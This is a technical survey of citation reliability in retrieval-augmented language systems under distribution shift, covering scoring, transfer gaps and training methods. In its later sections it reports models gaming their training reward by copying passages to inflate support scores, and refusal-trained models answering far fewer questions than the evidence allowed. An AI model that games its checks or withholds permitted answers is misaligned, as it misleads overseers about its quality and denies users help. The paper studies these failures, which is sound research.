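# Robustness of citations in retrieval-augmented systems under distribution shift

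## How retrieval-augmented systems cite, and what counts as a shift

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that looks up documents for each question and draws on them as well as on its training to answer. Many of these systems cite their sources so that readers can check the claims. Examples include AI search engines, research assistants that compile long reports, and company tools that answer from internal files. Developers usually tune and test the citations on a handful of public question sets, mostly in English, but users bring other questions, documents and languages. Researchers call this mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it handles in use a distribution shift. Citations that were reliable on the test set may not stay reliable under such a shift.

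### From question to cited answer

Most systems go through four stages, which *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists as chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. Chunking cuts the documents into short pieces. A search program called a retriever then finds the pieces closest to the question. Some retrievers match keywords, and the standard one is BM25. Others, called dense retrievers, convert the question and the text into lists of numbers and compare those, so they can match a question to a text that shares few of its words. A reranker reorders the results and keeps the best few. The language model then uses these pieces, called passages, to answer the question.

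In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built ALCE, the benchmark whose scoring most later work on citations borrows. For factual questions, their basic system searched Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words, short enough for a person to check quickly. They gave the model the top few passages, usually five, numbered them, and instructed it to put the number of the supporting passage after each statement.

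A model can cite while it writes, or it can draft the whole answer first and then look for a source for each claim in a second pass. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compare these approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. The timing of citation is separate from the timing of retrieval: a system can read retrieved passages, write an answer without citations, and then run a new search for sources to cite. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that 58% of the approaches that use outside sources retrieve them before writing, 18% afterwards and 4% during writing. In the other 20%, the user supplies the documents.

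Adding citations after the answer was written worked poorly in ALCE. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without any passages, then used a retriever to match each sentence to the closest passage. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, nearly as many as the 40.4% when the model was given passages and cited them as it wrote. But the cited passages supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model cited as it wrote. On reading the outputs, they found many sentences that were true but resembled no passage in the search results.

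Saxena and colleagues got the opposite ranking on ALCE's questions with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their most elaborate method of citing after writing included 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for the most elaborate method of citing while writing. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the later study's second pass searched repeatedly and verified the citations it attached, instead of making a single match. The later study also scored citations against a reference list, not by whether the passage supports the sentence. On a fact-checking dataset in the same study, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the reference citations, so probably neither approach is better in general.

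Commercial products do not always follow the pipeline. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), they may produce web addresses from the model's memory rather than from pages they opened.

### Correct, supported, and actually used

Calling a citation "right" can mean several things. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish these meanings in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose the system has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife, and it answers "Berlin".

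If the system cites the nightlife document, the answer is correct but the citation does not support it. A citation supports a claim when the claim follows from the cited passage, and a remark on nightlife does not establish which city is the capital. A citation can also support a wrong answer. If the first document had wrongly named Bonn, a system that repeated "Bonn" and cited that document would be wrong, but its citation would support the answer.

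Suppose the system answers "Berlin" and cites the document that gives that answer. The answer is correct and the passage supports it, but the model may have learned "Berlin" in training and would have written it whatever the document contained. A claim's provenance is where it came from, either the passages or the model's memory. Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised when the model produces a claim from memory and then finds a document that agrees with it. They call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. Citations that a second pass adds to a finished draft cannot be faithful, because they played no part in the writing, while those the model writes along with the answer may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

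Whether the cited passage produced the answer may matter little to a reader who only wants to confirm one fact, as long as the passage supports it. But Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law or medicine are often too complex for a quick check, so readers rely on the citation as an account of how the system reached its answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) adds that a passage cannot confirm a claim if it merely agrees with the claim and did not produce it. The paper reports cited claims that came from memory in all six models tested. Under a shift, a model that answers from memory and cites whatever agrees will look fine as long as the documents match its memory, but its citations will fail once they no longer do.

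A reader can judge support by comparing the passage with the claim, but this doesn't establish provenance, because a faithful citation and a post-rationalised one look identical. Testing provenance requires an intervention, such as changing the relevant fact in the document and seeing whether the answer changes too.

### How ALCE scores citations

ALCE measures support by treating each sentence of an answer as one statement and checking it with an entailment model. Entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models, estimate whether one text follows from another. ALCE uses one called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six collections of text pairs.

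Take a sentence *s* that cites a set of passages *C*.

- **Citation recall** is 1 for the sentence if *C* is not empty and *s* follows from all the passages in *C* joined together. Otherwise it is 0. The recall of the answer is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a single citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". Otherwise it is 0. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not support *s* and the remaining passages in *C* still support *s* without it. The precision of the answer is the average over its citations.

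Gao and colleagues report citation precision and recall separately. Later work often combines them into citation F1, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower value, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall.

For example, an answer might have three sentences. Sentence 1 cites passage 1, which supports it. Sentence 2 cites passages 2 and 3. Passage 2 is enough to support it, but passage 3 alone is not. Sentence 3 cites passage 4, which does not support it.

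| Sentence | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | passage 1: 1 |
| 2 | 1 | passage 2: 1; passage 3: 0 |
| 3 | 0 | passage 4: 0 |
| Whole answer | 2/3 | 2/4 |

F1 is then 2 × (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 + 2/3) = 4/7, or about 0.57. If passage 3 also supported sentence 2 by itself, it would be redundant but not irrelevant, and ALCE would not penalize it. Precision would rise to 3/4 and F1 to about 0.71. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because human writers often cite more than one source for an important claim, and readers may welcome the extra sources.

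The rule is stricter about partial support. If passage 3 supports half of sentence 2 and passage 2 supports all of it, passage 3 scores zero, even though a careful author might well cite both. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *ALiiCE* (2024), which splits sentences into smaller claims and scores each one, was developed partly in response. Human annotators agreed with ALCE's judgments on recall 85.1% of the time and on precision 77.6% of the time. When ALCE labeled a citation irrelevant, they agreed only 66.1% of the time. All of these checks used answers to ALCE's own questions, and a citation checker (any automatic method for judging support) can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, just as a citing model can.

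A system can also score high on citations while giving poor answers. Gao and colleagues tested a method that returns the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result. Its citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but its answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, less than half of ChatGPT's share.

Other studies use the same terms for different measures. Saxena and colleagues use "citation recall" to mean the share of reference citations that a system finds, which they measure without an entailment model. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in the literature, and *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes proposals to replace the entailment model with a general language model as judge. These differences alone make it risky to compare scores across papers.

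Two further scores evaluate the checkers themselves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "supported" and "not supported" classes. If 90% of claims are supported, a checker that approves every claim is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.47. AUROC is the chance that a checker gives a random supported claim a higher score than a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Computing it doesn't require a cut-off between "supported" and "not supported".

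### The kinds of shift

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) formally define a shift as a difference between training data and test data in the joint probability *p*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* is the right output. Since *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*), this can happen in two ways, separately or together. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right output for each input stays the same. In what they call label shift, the right output for a given input changes. For a citation checker, new topics would be a covariate shift, and new annotators who accept partial support where the old ones refused it would be a label shift.

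For citations, the shifts that researchers have tested include:

- another dataset, with the same task but different questions and a different style of answer
- harder reasoning, where no single passage holds the answer and the system must piece it together
- documents that contradict the model's memory
- documents that are irrelevant to the question or out of date
- another language, for the question, the documents or both
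- another field, such as biomedicine for a system whose training data came from computer science
- the live web, where pages change and nobody has selected them in advance

These shifts overlap, and the live web can contain all of the others at once. Deliberate attacks, such as planting a passage written to hijack a search engine's results, are a different problem because an adversary picks the inputs to cause a failure.

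### The transfer gap

Comparing a system's score on the data it was trained for with its score on new data can badly mislead as a measure of the damage from a shift, because the two datasets may differ in difficulty. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) show this with a thought experiment in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. A model trained on dataset A scores 90 on A and 75 on dataset B, a drop of 15 points that looks like a serious lack of robustness. If the same model trained on B would have scored 80 on B, then 10 of those points reflect B's greater difficulty, and only 5 come from training on A instead of B. If it would have scored 70, then training on A raised its score on B by 5 points.

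The useful measure is the transfer gap, which compares two systems built with the same method and tested on the target dataset. It is the score of the system trained on the target minus the score of the one trained on another dataset. Calderon and colleagues call this the Target Drop. The naive measure, which they call the Source Drop, is a system's score on the dataset it was trained on minus its score on the target. It equals the transfer gap plus the difference in difficulty between the two datasets. Across more than 14,000 shifts on seven language tasks, they found that a harder target often explained a large Source Drop.

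ALCE contains a small example of the same confusion between a harder dataset and a failure to generalise. Gao and colleagues trained a small question-answering model on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and used a retriever to add citations to its answers afterwards. Citation recall was 58.1% on ASQA and about 19 points lower, at 39.3%, on ELI5, a set of open "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. Most of this drop may come from ELI5 being harder, since ChatGPT, which they prompted but did not train on ASQA, dropped by more than 22 points between the same two datasets. Measuring the transfer gap would require training the same small model on ELI5, which they did not do.

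The main practical limit of the measure is that it needs training data from the target, which someone moving a system to a new field often lacks. Where the data exist, the gap can be large. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real chatbot queries by date, type of user and location. They trained models on one group, tested them on another, and compared them with models trained on the target group's own data. A language model acting as judge preferred the answers of the models trained on the target group in 73% of comparisons on average. A preference rate measures how often one answer was better, not by how much, so this is not a transfer gap in points, but the design follows the same logic.

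### Why "out-of-distribution" is a loose label

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same datasets as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. This distinction is clear for a small model trained from scratch, but less so for a large language model, which has already been pretrained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Developers seldom publish exactly what that text contains, and it may include the "new" test data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that a drop in the score may then reflect how far the test data are from everything the model has been trained on, including its pretraining data, rather than how far they are from the experimenter's training set. For instance, ALCE's factual questions rely on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, and a current language model has very probably been trained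 on that text in some form.

Researchers can be sure that test data are new to a model if they control what it was trained on. The first experiments in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) use a model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories without spelling mistakes, so any typo is certain to be new to it. Nobody can do this with a commercial model. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume their test data differ from the training data without checking. In their review of 449 papers, the share of such studies had been growing, which they attribute to huge training collections that outsiders cannot inspect.

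In work on citations, "out-of-distribution" usually means only "unlike the data used for tuning", the later and smaller round of training in which a model learns to answer and cite in a certain way. Seegmiller and Preum define their shifts this way. This narrower definition is workable, but good results under it call for caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the task itself changes.

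### Where a shift gets in

Three programs contribute to a citation score: the retriever, the writing model and the checker. A shift can enter through any of them.

Distribution shift has long caused problems for retrievers. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reviews BEIR, a test of ten retrieval methods on 18 datasets. Dense retrievers that beat BM25 on familiar data fell behind it on unfamiliar data, and biomedical questions, with their specialised vocabulary, were among the difficult cases. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tests newer retrievers, built on large language models, on 30 datasets. Those that take a task description along with the question did best on average, but those tuned for complex reasoning often generalised less well.

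Better retrieval can improve an answer's content without much improving its citations. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT five near-ideal passages for each ASQA question, picked so that together they contained as many of the expected facts as the top 100 search results. The share of expected facts in the answers rose from 40.4% to 48.9%, but citation recall rose only from 73.6% to 74.5%. About a quarter of the sentences still failed the check, and most of these failures must come from the writing model or the checker.

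The checker is the easiest of the three to overlook because its output looks like a measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution, so it also counts as a shift when an automatic judge is given text unlike its training data.

If citation recall falls from 75% to 60% when a system moves from general questions to medical ones, the drop could have several causes. The retriever may have missed the right papers, and the model answered from memory and cited the closest passages available. The retriever may have found the right papers, but the model put the wrong citation number after the claim. Or the citations may have been correct, but the entailment model used to check them failed to match a drug's brand name to its generic name. Citation recall can also stay high when retrieval fails. If the retriever returns off-topic passages and the model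 summarises them accurately, the citations support the text, but the user's question goes unanswered.

To find the cause, an experimenter has to hold some parts of the system fixed. *FIDES* (2026) argues that ordinary question-answering benchmarks don't separate whether the retriever found good evidence from whether the writing model followed it, so its experiments use a fixed passage and edit what it says. To isolate the checker, an experimenter can have people label a sample of the same citations.

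Working backwards from a failure to its cause is much less reliable, at least in systems that search several times before answering. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a fault at a known step of a three-step search, let the system continue, and tested whether diagnostic methods could locate the fault. One method, based on how well the retrieved evidence covered the question, found 91% of the faults at the first step and none at the second or third. It attributed 96% of all failures to the first step. A language model acting as judge and a method that repairs one step at a time located between 25% and 48% of the later faults. The samples were small, with between 21 and 43 failures per step. The experimenters also knew where each fault was, which an operator who sees a citation score fall would not.

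## Training on one question set and testing on another: ASQA and ELI5

Training a citing model on one question set and scoring it on another is a direct test of whether it generalises. Two papers, on the training methods CaLF and FineRef, report this test in both directions between ASQA and ELI5. They also report scores for models trained on the target set, which lets readers compute transfer gaps.

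### Two kinds of question

One of ASQA's ambiguous questions asks who has the highest goals in world football. A passage retrieved for it credits Pelé with 1,281 goals recognised by FIFA, but adds that a statistics foundation accepts only 767 and ranks him third. A good answer has to cover both counts. ELI5 is named after the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". According to *VeriCite* (2025), its questions are mostly non-factual and require long, logically coherent explanations.

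The two question sets also use different documents. For ASQA, ALCE searches Wikipedia with a dense retriever. For ELI5, it searches Common Crawl, a huge and messy copy of the web, with BM25. BM25 is fast enough for a collection of that size but finds fewer relevant passages. For a question about why soap operas are instantly identifiable, the top three passages were soap opera news, teaching material on Australian television, and a blog post about the film *The Hobbit*. The blog post happened to contain the answer, which is that soap operas run at 30 frames per second and films at 24.

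Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, called a question answerable if the top five retrieved passages supported at least one claim from the reference answer. By that standard, 610 of 948 ASQA questions (64%) were answerable, but only 207 of 1,000 ELI5 questions (21%). Moving from one set to the other therefore changes the quality of the search as well as the questions, the expected style and the documents.

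### How CaLF learns from its own answers

Good cited answers are expensive to write by hand, and ALCE supplies only four per dataset for training. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead has the model write its own training examples. The good ones are then selected with AlignScore, a small consistency-checking model that rates, from 0 to 1, how well a passage supports a sentence.

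1. The model writes varied answers to up to 1,000 training questions, with three retrieved passages for each. In the first round its prompt includes hand-written examples. To add variety, the program also swaps some of the citations for other retrieved passages.
2. AlignScore rates the candidates. The program keeps an answer only if its citation recall, its citation precision and its coverage of the expected facts all exceed a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 at a time until at least three answers pass.
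3. The model trains on the accepted answers and the four hand-written ones.
4. The retrained model writes new candidates. The cycle stops when the share of accepted answers no longer rises, or after eight rounds.

CaLF also changes how the model learns from each answer. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the model equally for every token (a word or part of a word) that it fails to predict. CaLF weights the tokens:

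loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ *w*ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the model gave to token *t*, and *w*ₜ is that token's weight, between 0 and 1. The weights come from Shapley values, a game-theory method that divides AlignScore's rating of a sentence among its tokens according to how much each contributed. In a sentence about who played a part in *Planet of the Apes*, the actor's name gets a high weight and "of" gets a low one. Citation markers always get a weight of 1.

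Adding the filtered answers and the weighting each improved citation recall when Aly and colleagues tested them on ASQA with Mistral-Orca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Recall was 57.5% after training on the four hand-written examples alone, 75.8% with the filtered answers added, and 84.1% with the weighting as well.

### How FineRef adds a reflection and a correction

CaLF's citation check tests whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it, but not whether the passage is relevant to the question, so a model can pass by accurately citing something off-topic. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this in *FineRef*, which trains a model to write a first answer, a reflection that labels each citation in it, and then a corrected answer.

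To build training examples, Peng and colleagues first had the model attempt an answer. They scored each citation with AlignScore and labeled low-scoring ones "mismatch". A reranker then checked whether the remaining citations were relevant to the question, and those that weren't were labeled "irrelevance". GPT-4o used these labels to rewrite the attempt. Peng and colleagues added the rewrite to the training data only if it reached a citation F1 of 0.8 and an answer score of 0.45, and beat the attempt on both. After a first round of training, the model generated its own chains of attempt, reflection and correction, and they added those that met the same criteria.

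In a final stage, the model practised by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of showing examples to imitate. There were three kinds of reward:

- **For the reflection:** +1 for each correctly labelled citation and −1 for each wrong label, averaged over the citations. A model that labels eight out of ten correctly earns 0.6.
- **For the attempt and the correction:** +1 each if the citations and the answer both reach set scores, otherwise −1.
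- **For improvement:** +1 if the correction is at least as good as the attempt on both scores, otherwise −1.

On ASQA with Mistral-Orca-7B, the correction step raised citation F1 from 77.4 to 84.7 and the share of expected answers from 38.6% to 43.1%. When Peng and colleagues removed the "irrelevance" label from training, citation F1 fell by about 3 points and the share of expected answers by 3.5 points.

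### The transfer gaps

The table gives citation F1 for Mistral-Orca-7B. "Few-shot" is a baseline trained only on the four hand-written examples. A negative gap means training on the other dataset worked better.

| Method | Test set | Trained on the test set's own training data | Trained on the other dataset | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | ASQA | 62.6 | 71.7 | −9.1 |
| CaLF | ASQA | 81.5 | 79.5 | 2.0 |
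| FineRef | ASQA | 84.9 | 81.3 | 3.6 |
| Few-shot | ELI5 | 57.7 | 40.4 | 17.3 |
| CaLF | ELI5 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 15.8 |
| FineRef | ELI5 | 76.3 | 59.1 | 17.2 |

Models trained on ELI5 do nearly as well on ASQA as models trained on ASQA itself, but models trained on ASQA lose 16 to 17 points on ELI5.

Comparing one model's scores across the two datasets mixes the effect of changing datasets with their difference in difficulty. FineRef trained on ASQA scores 84.9 on ASQA and 59.1 on ELI5, but 8.6 points of that 25.8-point drop reflect ELI5 being harder. FineRef trained on ELI5 scores higher on ASQA (81.3) than on ELI5 (76.3), although it still scores lower on ASQA than the version trained on ASQA.

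The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because Aly and colleagues averaged three training runs for the same-dataset scores but used a single run for transfer. When that run is used for both scores, CaLF's gaps become about 4.4 points on ASQA and 11.9 on ELI5. The few-shot baseline's gain on ASQA grows to about 15 points, and its loss on ELI5 shrinks to about 14. The direction of the effect stays the same, but differences of two or three points between methods mean little. FineRef beats CaLF by 1.8 points in both transfer tests, less than the standard deviation of CaLF's same-dataset scores (2.5 points on ASQA and 4.2 on ELI5). FineRef scores a little higher than CaLF everywhere, but these results don't show that it transfers better.

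The choice of base model matters more. Aly and colleagues also ran CaLF on Llama-2-7B-chat. It scored 73.1 on ASQA after training on ELI5, slightly above the 70.4 it reached after training on ASQA itself. But it scored only 36.5 on ELI5 after training on ASQA, compared with 66.5 after training on ELI5. The few-shot baseline scored 32.9 on ELI5, so most of CaLF's advantage had disappeared. Their conclusion that the ability to cite "robustly transfers" to unseen datasets holds for ASQA as the target, but not for ELI5.

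A transfer gap is only meaningful if both models had similar amounts of training data. In the few-shot baseline, each model used four examples. CaLF used four examples and up to 1,000 questions from either dataset, so its gap doesn't come from a difference in the number of human labels. But its filter's threshold adapts to the dataset, and the number of self-written answers that pass can differ, which could account for some of the gap. Peng and colleagues also start from four annotated examples in their main experiments, but they describe the transfer runs only as training on one domain and testing on the other. If the amounts of data differed, FineRef's gaps would reflect both the shift and the difference in data size. Its gaps are close to CaLF's, so a large difference in data size seems unlikely.

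### Why the loss is larger on ELI5

Aly and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on ELI5 to its documents and the scope of its questions, which differ greatly from those of the Wikipedia-based datasets. Results from a third training set, HAGRID, are consistent with this explanation. HAGRID has questions about particular people, places and things, answered from Wikipedia. CaLF scored 54.6 on ELI5 after training on HAGRID, close to the 57.3 it scored after training on ASQA.

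A difference between two datasets is the same whichever one is used for training, so it can't by itself explain why performance drops in only one direction. Training on a dataset that shares Wikipedia with ASQA also didn't help much, as CaLF scored 80.0 on ASQA after training on HAGRID and 79.5 after training on ELI5.

A more likely explanation is that the two datasets train the model in different habits. Most ELI5 searches return little useful material, and the filter accepts only answers that the passages support. A model trained on ELI5 therefore learns to write only what it can cite, which also works when the passages are good. A model trained on ASQA usually sees good passages during training, so it may fill gaps from memory when the passages are bad.

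The correctness scores are consistent with this. In the matching run, CaLF trained on ELI5 gave 18.6% of the claims expected on ELI5, and CaLF trained on ASQA gave 20.4%. Counting only claims that the retrieved passages support, both gave 12.5%, so the ASQA-trained model's extra correct claims were not in its passages. FineRef's share of expected claims also rose under transfer, from 21.4% to 23.6%, while its citation F1 fell by 17 points. This evidence is indirect, and a better test would give the ASQA-trained model near-ideal passages for ELI5 and see whether the gap closes.

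Human raters gave CaLF trained on ELI5 an informativeness score of 3.3 out of 5 on that dataset, compared with 4.13 for the few-shot baseline. Aly and colleagues attribute the lower score to frequent retrieval errors, because the model still wrote answers that were well supported by the poor passages but did not help much with the question.

The style of the answers also did not transfer from ASQA to ELI5. MAUVE measures how closely a set of texts resembles human-written ones. On ELI5, CaLF's MAUVE score was 62.7 when it was trained on ELI5 and 31.3 when it was trained on ASQA. CaLF trained on ELI5 showed no such loss when tested on ASQA.

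The few-shot baseline's improvement on ASQA is odd, since a model should do best with examples from the target. It is probably not luck in one run, because Llama-2-7B-chat also improves, from 55.0 to 64.9. The ELI5 examples may be better training data. With Mistral-Orca-7B, training on ASQA's four examples gave short answers (61 tokens on average) with 37.3% of the expected facts, but only 25.8% counting just those the passages support. After training on ELI5's examples, the answers averaged 94 tokens and the two figures were 38.5% and 31.4%, so less of the content came from outside the passages. With four examples, one or two unusual ones could cause this. More examples do not always help, since fine-tuning on 335 from HAGRID gave only 51.3 on ASQA. CaLF's filtered answers make the model much less dependent on the original four examples, which may be why CaLF shows no such improvement with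 Mistral-Orca-7B.

Even the reduced scores on ELI5 are well above an untrained model's. After training on ASQA, CaLF scored 57.3 and FineRef 59.1, while Mistral-Orca-7B scored 10.4 without training or examples. In Gao and colleagues' 2023 tests, ChatGPT scored 50.5 and GPT-4 46.9 when prompted with examples.

### When the training filter resembles the scorer

CaLF and FineRef both use AlignScore to decide what counts as a good citation in training, and TRUE, ALCE's entailment model, to score the result. The two checkers differ in design, size and most of their training data, but they do very similar jobs. A model trained to score well on one may therefore learn to raise its scores on both without improving its citations.

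Aly and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which TRUE both filters the training data and scores the citations. On a benchmark of summaries, TRUE was a weaker checker than AlignScore, with an AUROC of 0.827 against 0.848. Yet filtering with TRUE gave a citation F1 of 81.9 on ASQA, compared with 74.0 for AlignScore and 77.7 for a third checker, whose AUROC was 0.878. These runs used a reduced version of CaLF, with only 32 accepted answers and no token weighting. They suggest that using the same model as filter and scorer can raise the score by several points without improving the citations. Filtering with AlignScore should inflate scores less, but probably still does so to some extent. The inflation could also exaggerate the transfer gaps, if a model learns AlignScore's quirks mainly on the kind of text it trains on.

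Human ratings indicate that much of the gain is real when there is no shift, but no one rated the transferred models. Raters judged 30 answers per model and dataset, and CaLF's citation F1 was 93.7 on ASQA and 82.7 on ELI5, against 65.2 and 68.7 for the few-shot baseline. The sample was small, and some raters had co-written the paper. The raters also counted partial support towards precision, which ALCE often does not.

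Training against a checker can also teach a model to copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied rewards based on the share of sentences that a checker finds supported. Their experiments measure support from all the passages together, not individual citations, but the problem would apply to citation rewards too. If *s*₁ is the share of the model's own sentences that have support, *s*₂ the same share for copied sentences, and *r* the proportion of sentences it copies, then

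reward = *s*₁ + *r* × (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

Based on human labels for one dataset, *s*₁ was 87.8% and *s*₂ was 98.1%. A model could therefore raise its reward from 87.8 to 98.1 by copying everything, without making its own writing more reliable. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on such a reward, its ASQA score rose from 87.1 to 98.9. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of copied text nearly doubled to 72.8%, and the share of expected facts included in the answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

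Their remedy gives credit only to sentences that the model did not copy, that say more than the question already does, and that the passages support. They trained four models on ASQA and one other dataset, then tested them on those two and on three held-out datasets, including ELI5. Checkers not used in training scored the results. In every combination of model and dataset, the models made fewer unsupported statements of their own and more supported ones. At the median, the error rate fell by 38% and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. Training against a checker can therefore produce gains that other checkers confirm on new data, but the reward has to rule out the shortcuts.

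CaLF doesn't seem to rely on wholesale copying, at least on ASQA. Copied passages earn near-perfect citation scores, as in ALCE's test, but Aly and colleagues found that copied passages scored only 11.8 on MAUVE, compared with 80.1 for CaLF's answers.

### Irrelevant passages and refusals

Peng and colleagues also tested their model with worse search results on the same kind of question. For each question, they replaced one random passage with a distractor, a fluent but off-topic text. They report that CaLF and the few-shot baseline got substantially worse, particularly in the share of expected answers, while FineRef kept a significant lead on both that measure and citation F1. They don't state the size of the drops in the text. FineRef was already ahead with clean passages, so its continued lead alone doesn't show that noise hurts it less. Replacing a passage can also remove evidence needed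 for the answer, so the test combines the effects of distraction and missing evidence. Adding a distractor while keeping all the original passages would separate the two.

When the passages contain no answer, a model can also decline to give one. Song and colleagues trained models to do this with a method called Trust-Align. They took about 10,000 questions from ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI (whose questions have lists of answers) and combined them with both useful and useless passages. Each training example had a good response, which was a properly cited answer or, if the passages were insufficient, a refusal. It also had a bad response, which was a real mistake by a fine-tuned model, such as a wrong citation or an answer that should have been a refusal. Training on 19,000 of these response pairs made the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.

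On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists that was not in the training data, Trust-Align on LLaMA-3-8B reached a citation F1 of 70.1. FRONT, the training method from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, reached 56.7 with the same base model. But the Trust-Align model answered only 16% of the questions, while FRONT answered 99%. Refusals contain no citations, so the Trust-Align score covers only the questions it answered, which were presumably easier to cite. The retrieved passages could answer only about 31% of the questions, so some refusals were correct, but the model still answered only about half as many as it could have.

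The result also varied with the base model. FRONT scored higher on three of the nine, including LLaMA-2-7B (74.8 to 62.5). The highest Trust-Align score, 78.4, came from LLaMA-3.2-3B, which answered only 7% of the questions. If a model can refuse, its citation score should be reported with the share of questions it answered. Since no one trained a version on ExpertQA, these scores can't be used to calculate a transfer gap.

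### Newer training methods on unseen datasets

Two papers from 2026 report high citation scores on datasets outside their methods' training data. *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models. One reads the passages and lists the points they support, with the sources for each, and the other turns that list into a cited answer. The training questions came from ASQA and from FRONT's training set. With the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B, CAGE scored 80.7 on ASQA and 77.3 on the unseen ExpertQA, compared with 66.8 and 51.4 for Trust-Align with the same base model. CAGE can also refuse to answer, so the same caution about answered questions applies. It scored only 43.1 on ELI5, far below its ExpertQA score, so a dataset's difficulty can matter more than whether the model has trained on similar questions.

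An ordinary language model treats a citation marker such as "[2]" as just a symbol. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the marker's internal representation with an average of the representations of the words in document 2, so that the marker carries some of the document's meaning. Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on synthetic question-answer data and tested it on ALCE's datasets.

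| Training on the same synthetic data | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.1 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| C2-Cite | 75.3 | 54.8 | 29.6 |

These scores don't measure transfer gaps either, but both rows use the same training data, so the differences of 28 points on ASQA and 29 on ELI5 come from the training method. On QAMPARI, where answers are lists rather than explanations, the method raised the score by only 4 points.

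## Testing trained citation checkers on unfamiliar datasets: AttributionBench

The transfer gaps for CaLF and FineRef depend on TRUE, ALCE's entailment model. If TRUE judges ELI5 answers less accurately than ASQA answers, some of the difference between the two datasets comes from the checker. Testing this requires hand-labelled claims from several datasets. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) collects such claims from seven datasets, trains checkers on four of them, and tests the checkers on all seven.

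### Seven datasets, two labels

Each item consists of a claim from a machine-written answer, the evidence cited for it, and a human judgment of whether the evidence supports the claim. The original datasets used different labels, which Li and colleagues reduced to two, counting partial support as no support. Half of the claims in each dataset are supported, so a checker that guesses at random would score about 50 in macro-F1.

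| Dataset | What it contains | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Questions from 484 experts in 32 fields, who judged the answers of GPT-4 and Bing Chat themselves | 4,442 | 612 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Answers from four AI search engines to exam, debate, how-to and everyday questions | 4,784 | 600 |
| AttributedQA | Short factual answers with evidence from Wikipedia | 2,000 | 230 |
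| LFQA | Long answers to ELI5 questions, written by several language models | 2,096 | 168 |
| BEGIN | Replies by small, older chatbots that had background text to draw on | none | 436 |
| HAGRID | GPT-3.5's answers to factual questions, with evidence from Wikipedia | none | 1,088 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | Sentences from New Bing's answers to questions in 12 fields | none | 162 |

The first four datasets supply 13,322 training items and 1,610 in-distribution test items. The other three supply 1,686 out-of-distribution items. Li and colleagues split the datasets by size and kept any question from appearing in both groups, but they did not measure how much the groups differed. HAGRID takes its evidence from Wikipedia, as AttributedQA does, and both ExpertQA and AttrEval-GenSearch include answers from Bing. BEGIN, which contains chatbot conversations, looks least like the training data.

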